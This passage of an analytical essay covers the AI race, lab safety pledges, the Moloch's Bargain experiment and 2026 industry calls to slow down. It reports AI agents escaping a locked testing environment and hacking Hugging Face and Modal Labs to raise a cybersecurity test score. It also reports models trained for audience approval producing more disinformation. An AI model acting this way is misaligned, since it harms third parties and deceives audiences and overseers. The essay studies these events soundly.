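The AI race may also not be a trap. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always develop unsafely earn 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, against 59 each for two that always develop safely. Each company also risks losing everything, and that risk grows with its unsafe choices. Racing leaves both worse off only if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent for a company that is unsafe throughout. Below that, both do better by racing, which fits Boeree's comment to Topol that she would want more competition if safety were easy. The experiment also found that falling behind drove players towards unsafe choices, which matches her account of the executive who sees a rival pulling ahead.

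Researchers don't agree on one label for the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In her talk, Boeree described the first kind of contest and asked leaders to pursue the second. Her request is most realistic where a company loses little by adopting safe practices as long as its rivals adopt them too.

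### Training models to win an audience

The one experiment named after Moloch, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), tested whether language models become less honest when training rewards them for winning people over. This is a different kind of competition from the AI race. The experiment used two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories.

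For each task, the researchers trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or stories and tested them on another 1,024. A model wrote competing versions of a message, and an audience of 20 people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One method trained the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims, populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

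Bad behaviour became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were told to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a model invented a silicone case for a watch, and in one news post, a model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent under the same training.

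The link between winning and lying is weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. It pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. They also compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so some of the change may come from extra training of any kind. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. The training had made the pitches more persuasive, but this doesn't show whether the false claims persuaded people.

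The results are mostly relevant to Boeree's media example. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked, much as a website does when it tests every headline and keeps the winner, and this also produced some falsehoods. The experiment provides little evidence about a race between labs, because nobody in it had to decide whether to delay a release or skip a safety test. A company that trained its chatbot on users' approval might get a similar result even if it had no rivals.

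## What became of the pledges and the hope of coordination

### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months of its planned four years. Goldman (2024) reported that its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised computing power. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

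According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's actual share of OpenAI's computing power was 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI had promised a fixed amount, so a share that small could have met the promise only if the company's total computing power had grown at least tenfold in ten months.

Rivalry may explain part of this, because a chip used for alignment research can't also serve customers or train the next product. But the promised amount became easier to set aside as OpenAI bought more chips. Events inside the company probably mattered too. In November 2023, a month after the talk, Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and he was rarely seen afterwards. According to Tech Brew, Altman later said in an interview that much of the traditional thinking on AI safety didn't suit his "vibes". A chief executive with that view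 might neglect an alignment team even without a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise to pause stayed in its responsible scaling policy for almost two and a half years. The company revised the policy in October 2024 and again in spring 2025, then removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Boeree had praised Anthropic, but its reasoning was very close to that of the well-meaning executive in her talk.

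GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research centre, sets out what replaced the promise. Some protections became recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for guarding models against theft. Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. It added Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a detailed list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July and kept this structure. The policy still commits Anthropic to report on its risks whatever its rivals do, but it no longer contains the promise to stop if its safety measures fall behind. The behaviour of rivals was a main reason for dropping the pause, even though a footnote in the 2023 policy had kept Anthropic from using a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own.

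Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic's board had always been free to change the policy, so the company broke none of its own rules. But a promise does little to reassure rivals if a company can drop it when it becomes burdensome. A board member defended the new version as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Greenberg's idea for keeping athletes clean, a commitment they could prove in advance, works only if they can't back out of it.

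### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already made some of its safety rules depend on what its rivals did. In April 2025, it revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. In 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

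The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet once a race has begun. In the earlier example of two labs, the first to speed up adds 16 percentage points to the chance of disaster, which the condition should rule out. The second adds only 2, and could argue that this isn't a meaningful increase. If every lab had this condition and applied it honestly, none would start a race, but one reckless newcomer could lead all the others to speed up.

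The same clause might also discourage recklessness. If a disaster lowers each lab's payoff by 10, a lab that goes fast while its rival stays careful can expect 6.4. If the rival is sure to speed up too, the lab can expect only 2, less than the 4.7 it would get if both stayed careful. This works only if the labs can see each other's safeguards and react quickly. OpenAI's clause also refers only to systems that a rival releases, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a rival used only internally.

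GovAI notes that version 3.0 commits Anthropic to matching a competitor's protections if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. This is a small race to the top, but the promise doesn't cover the expensive improvements that companies are most tempted to skip.

### Grades for safety

Boeree wanted companies to compete over safety, which requires a way to compare them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one attempt. A panel of experts grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results of the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, and the grades for two areas. The existential safety grade covers how a company is preparing for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

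| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
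| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, and four got worse. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points, so its decline may be slight. The leading companies did best at publishing information and much worse at preparing for the dangers that most worried Boeree. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These four include all three companies Boeree praised.

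The scores combine technical risk assessment with factors such as governance and transparency, and they don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. The institute also campaigns on the issue, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A company that rejects the institute's view of existential risk is likely to score badly in that area.

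Still, the wide spread of grades fits poorly with the simplest version of the trap, in which everyone who keeps a demanding standard loses to those who drop it. The three companies with the best grades are also among the leaders in AI. They may be able to do more safety work because they are ahead, but the work has not made them fall behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes how safety practices can help a company recruit. When people join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Boeree had said that labs which wait may lose engineers who want to work on the latest models. Both effects could be real, since an engineer may want a careful employer that is also ahead.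 Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field by staying ahead.

### Asking for common limits

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They had hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

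A week later, staff at the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the effort in a statement reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. If the race is a stag hunt, tools that let the labs check on one another could be enough to change what they do.

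Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had come too early, because studying the dangers of such weak models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, recounts that he changed his mind because AI systems across the industry were now helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack.

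Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed Amodei's essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who runs the company behind xAI's models, had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. But agreeing with an essay is easier than slowing down, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just another attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

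Amodei's own argument shows why they might hesitate. He wrote that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects would overtake them. Even if the American labs trusted one another completely, the same problem would remain between the two countries.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the first joint agreement, a one-page accord, at the White House on 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump described it as "morally binding". In practice, the companies would police themselves, much as they had under the pledges Boeree praised. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

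On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to independent audits and let outside evaluators work inside their labs. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, under which labs would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

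Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small, custom models that businesses use. This is a fair objection to audits and risk assessments if they apply to everyone, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which would most burden companies that use their own strongest models to build better ones, including Anthropic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally chilly reception outside Anthropic.

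The US government had already made its position fairly clear. In September, Sacks said developers were responsible for making their technology safe and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On the day of the White House accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology (Basu). Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

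### Stopping alone

OpenAI paused after the July break-ins, before the companies had agreed on any common limit. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, we would not expect such restraint, but this was a mild test of the trap because stopping may have been in OpenAI's interest whatever its rivals did. The pause followed a failure in its own systems, and it had good reason to expect much of the blame if another model escaped. OpenAI also kept releasing products, and presented a large set of them at its developer conference on 29 September. That day, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

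Anthropic's restraint was more clearly voluntary. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which he called very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check how much the delay set Anthropic back, because they don't know when training would otherwise have begun.

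Anthropic also said that when a new model advances the frontier, it would try waiting 14 days before using the model in research to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. A wait of that length could use up most of a company's lead if its rivals didn't wait too. The difference between the two waits roughly shows how much more restraint Anthropic is prepared to accept when its rivals must also accept it.

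### Pressure, profit or a change of mind

Competitive pressure explains Anthropic's choices better than it explains OpenAI's broken promise. In February, Anthropic said it wouldn't bind itself to stop while others continued, and in the autumn it asked for rules that would slow everyone. These positions are consistent with each other, and we would expect them from a lab in a stag hunt that doesn't trust the other players. They also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which a lab gains from a rule that binds everyone but would break a mere promise.

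The companies also have commercial reasons to behave this way. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, at a time when Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei presented Anthropic as a model of responsible development less than two weeks after it listed on the stock market. Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may not have been much of a sacrifice.

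Self-interest doesn't explain everything. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely, which would be unlikely to protect a lead. Amodei's stated reasons also refer to events shortly before he changed his position. A sincere change of mind can still suit a company's interests, and the public statements alone don't show how much each motive contributed.

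Boeree said that the people in the race had more influence over it than regulators did. This was largely true in Washington in 2026, where the federal government left safety to the companies. The companies used that influence to pause or delay some training, but they also withdrew their more demanding promises. Their leaders now want governments to do what they say companies can't do alone. Companies have had to respond to the laws that do exist. OpenAI published a separate framework in 2026 to explain how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, and it can't rewrite those laws when a rival moves ahead.
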